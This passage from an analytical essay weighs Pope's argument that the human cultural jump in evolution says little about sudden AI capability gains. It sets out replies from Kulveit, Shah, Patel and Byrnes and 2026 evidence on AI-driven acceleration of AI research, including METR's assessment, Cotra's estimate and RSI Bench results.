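To repeat what happened in evolution, developers would have to train a network for a billion steps, delete it, make one small change to the design and start again. Pope points out that nobody does this, because it would be an absurd use of computing power. He argues that the same amount of computing produces more ability when it trains one big model than when it is split among millions of tiny ones. Some researchers have tried nesting one learning process inside another, but in the example Pope gives, the inner process used only 10 to 40 times as much computing as the outer one. Later work achieved about the same performance with almost none of the inner computing.

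Developers do waste something when they train each new model from scratch. Pope's answer is that each leading model uses far more computing than the one before, so recovering the earlier work would help little. If each model uses *r* times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together used

1/*r* + 1/*r*² + 1/*r*³ + … = 1/(*r* − 1)

of what the newest one uses. That is 11 per cent if *r* is 10, and 50 per cent if *r* is 3. Even perfect reuse would be a tiny gain compared with a factor of 100,000.

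The essay does not consider the waste that occurs when models run for users without learning from it. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a podcast, writes in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026) that this use takes 30 to 50 per cent of an AI company's computing and does almost nothing to improve the models. Measured in computing alone, this waste is also modest, because if half the computing goes to users, making all of it count as training would only double the total. But Patel's main point is that some information appears only when models are in use, such as how a particular firm works and which mistakes a model makes there. A model might learn more from an hour of that experience than from another hour with a textbook. Pope is right that AI training has no billionfold waste of computing to remove, but the amount of computing does not measure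 the value of the unused experience.

Pope accepts that AI progress could become very fast through either of two feedback loops. AI systems could contribute to AI research, and progress would speed up sharply at about the point where they contribute more than people do. They could also seek out training data for new abilities, for instance by running and analysing biological experiments much faster than human scientists. Pope expects both loops to produce a smaller relative jump than culture did, because neither would release a learning process thousands of times faster than anything before it.

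### A wider channel or a new kind of search?

Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, disputes the history. Animals have many ways to pass things on without genes. Young animals imitate their parents, and beavers inherit dams. Kulveit also points to mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey acts and when it watches another do the same thing. They make up about a tenth of the neurons in two areas of the monkey brain, which he takes as a sign that monkeys can learn a great deal by watching. Since passing on knowledge is so obviously useful, he would find it surprising if such a large gain had gone unused until humans evolved.

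The evidence from mirror neurons is fairly weak, because a neuron that responds to an action doesn't necessarily help the watcher learn it. Kulveit's broader point has better support. The chimpanzees in van Leeuwen's puzzle-box experiment could evidently learn more from one another than they normally did, but none of them had the skill until the experimenters trained a demonstrator.

Kulveit suggests that the decisive event may have been when culture became a search process of its own. As ideas spread, people keep some and drop others, so a population tries many variants at once and the results outlive everyone involved. This process can begin abruptly. Suppose 100 people know a technique and each teaches it to an average of 0.95 people in the next generation. After 50 generations, about 8 people know it. If each teaches it to 1.05 people instead, about 1,150 know it. A slight improvement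 in teaching can therefore determine whether a population's ideas die out or last long enough to compete and combine.

He also imagines a world in which reciting one exact string of 128 bits casts a spell that makes human ancestors much fitter. They might have been able to pass on millions of bits and still have lacked those 128. If the human jump depended on finding something like this, perhaps symbolic language, the jump would be little evidence of how much information animals could transmit.

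Pope replied that the animals' channels were already saturated, so they gave each generation only a fixed advantage. Pope argued that only the human channel let useful information keep accumulating faster than it would through genes alone. For example, suppose genes add one unit of information per generation, and young animals can also learn up to 50 units from their parents. After 1,000 generations, the species has 1,050 units instead of 1,000. If culture instead adds ten new units every generation and keeps them, the total is 11,000.

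This describes the difference between human and animal traditions well, since swamp sparrows seem to have kept the same song syllables for centuries without building on them, but it does not explain the difference. Kulveit denies that the animal channels were full, and thinks animals passed on no more because the benefits would not have outweighed the disadvantages. The chimpanzee evidence supports his view. Pope's answer also does not explain why human culture is open-ended. If a new ability such as language was responsible, "more information transmitted" is a result of the jump rather than its cause.

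The disagreement matters for AI because Pope's conclusion is conditional. If we understand the mechanism behind the human jump, and AI development lacks that mechanism, then the human case is no evidence about AI. Kulveit denies that we understand the mechanism. But he offers little reason to expect a jump, and he shares Pope's scepticism about drawing strong conclusions from human evolution. His argument means we can't use the human case to rule out a jump in AI, but forecasting one requires evidence from AI itself.

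### Would one large mind need a culture?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether AI would have to follow the human path. He was discussing a model in which bigger brains learn more but take disproportionately more resources to feed and grow. Social learning is very efficient for such brains. Suppose one brain needs *N*² units of resources to discover *N* units of knowledge. A single brain would then need 10,000 units of resources to discover 100 units of knowledge, while 100 small brains that each discovered one would need 100 in total. The small brains would also have to learn from one another, but even if this quadrupled the resources each one needed, the total would be only 400.

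Shah expected the cost of an AI system to grow roughly in proportion to its size. One large system could then discover the 100 units at a cost of 100, and there would be no other system to share them with. It also need not die, so it would not have to pass its knowledge to a successor. On this view, people needed culture because of limits on brain size and lifespan that AI need not share. Shah added that AI would still need social learning in practice to use what people already know.

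Large language models fit both halves of this, since developers have made them very large and they learn mostly from human writing. But they still face some limits on lifespan. A conversation takes up more memory as it grows, at about 320 kilobytes a token for one model with 70 billion weights, according to Patel. A million tokens would need 320 gigabytes. When an instance runs out of memory, it has to leave notes for the next one.

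Shah's calculation also leaves out time. One mind that makes 100 discoveries in sequence may cost no more than 100 minds that make one each, but it could take 100 times as long. Developers therefore have a reason to run many copies that share results, even when a single mind would cost no more.

### Do digital minds gain from better transmission?

In the human jump, people gained from cultural transmission, they gained quickly, and the gain took them beyond anything they had been taught. Digital minds can show some of these changes without the others, so the evidence since 2023 needs to be sorted by which change it concerns.

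Digital minds gain from sharing. Copies that average their updates learn from text they never saw, and agents can build on one another's theorems. The large remaining gain would come from pooling what copies learn on the job, which most deployed models lose when a conversation ends. This would be the nearest AI equivalent to humans passing on knowledge that would otherwise be lost when they die. In 2023, Kulveit cited this forgetting in GPT-4 as a sign that AI systems learn far less efficiently than they could.

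Patel gives one reason why pooling is difficult. A single working session may teach a person plenty, but a model needs far more examples before training changes its weights usefully. Models that already learn from their users avoid this problem by learning the same thing from every user. The programming tool Cursor, for example, has a model that learns from over 400 million requests a day to predict which suggested edits users will accept. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), Patel expects developers to eventually combine different users' versions into one model, but thinks this may be harder than updating a version for one user.

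### Is the gain sudden?

The clearest evidence of a speed-up concerns the first of Pope's feedback loops. METR, an outside group that evaluates AI systems, had unusual access to Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the underlying figures. Scores on Anthropic's own index of benchmark results grew 1.9 times as fast as before, but the factor was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found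 most informative.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much faster the researchers themselves must be working:

1. A model's overall ability depends on how much computing goes into training it and on how good the training methods are. If only the methods improve faster, they must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3.
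2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery goes with the square root of labour, so a factor of 2 to 3 takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to about ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a factor of about 12, which is encouragingly close to the estimate. Both numbers are rough, though, and the estimate depends heavily on the assumption in the second step.

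Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, similarly reads METR's findings as showing no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems without human help.) But in the same calculation, a tenfold increase in effective labour has only doubled the rate of progress, which is a reason for caution. Progress will keep accelerating only if each improvement in the models adds enough research labour to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas and the limited computing available for experiments.

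So far, this looks like what Pope allowed for. A doubling within about a year is fast, but far below the essay's factor of 100,000. It is also poor evidence for a cultural jump, since an AI system that writes code quickly would speed up research even if it never shared anything with another AI. METR's estimate does not separate the benefit of sharing from the benefit of capable assistants.

Pooling experience from millions of conversations could still produce a more abrupt gain if one method suddenly made pooling work. But a gradual start seems more likely, because companies have good reason to release partial versions and pooling already works for narrow tasks such as predicting edits.

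### Does it go beyond what people had already taught them?

Steven Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), argues that Pope's account is incomplete. Scientific progress requires people to generate and pass on ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on those. Pope mostly covers how ideas are passed on, which is enough to keep up with human knowledge but not to go far beyond it. Byrnes gives the example of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper, who come out knowing more mathematics without any new data.

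Byrnes judged in early 2025 that public AI models could not yet combine all three to any significant degree. That has changed in mathematics, where Claude's improved bound on the zeros in the Riemann hypothesis went beyond what human writing contained. But proof checkers can do much of the selecting in mathematics, while in most other fields the researcher has to judge whether an idea makes sense before any test exists.

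AI research is an intermediate case, because experiments can score an idea but someone has to decide which experiments to run. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked AI agents to invent a training technique that matched one human researchers had recently published, which the models had never seen. The agents' best attempts achieved at most 15 per cent of the human technique's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, gave agents 45 AI research tasks, each with a working baseline to improve. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed an average of 29.7 per cent of the gap between the baseline and the best possible score. On tasks about pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model, no model averaged more than 6.2 per cent. Some of these scores understate the agents' progress, because the best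 possible score can be zero loss, which no language model could reach on ordinary text.

These results are compatible with METR's, because an AI system can make researchers much faster by writing code and running experiments while people choose the direction. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes much the same division of work. In some projects AI systems propose and test their own ideas, but people still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

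Pope and Byrnes also disagree about how far AI could get by thinking alone. Pope expects that an AI will need new data from a field to get much better at it, just as human scientists need experiments. Byrnes thinks good judgement is often scarcer than data, because some scientists learn far more than others from the same number of measurements, and many published results have never been analysed properly. If Byrnes is right, an AI with good judgement could go well beyond current human knowledge in some fields just by working through existing papers.
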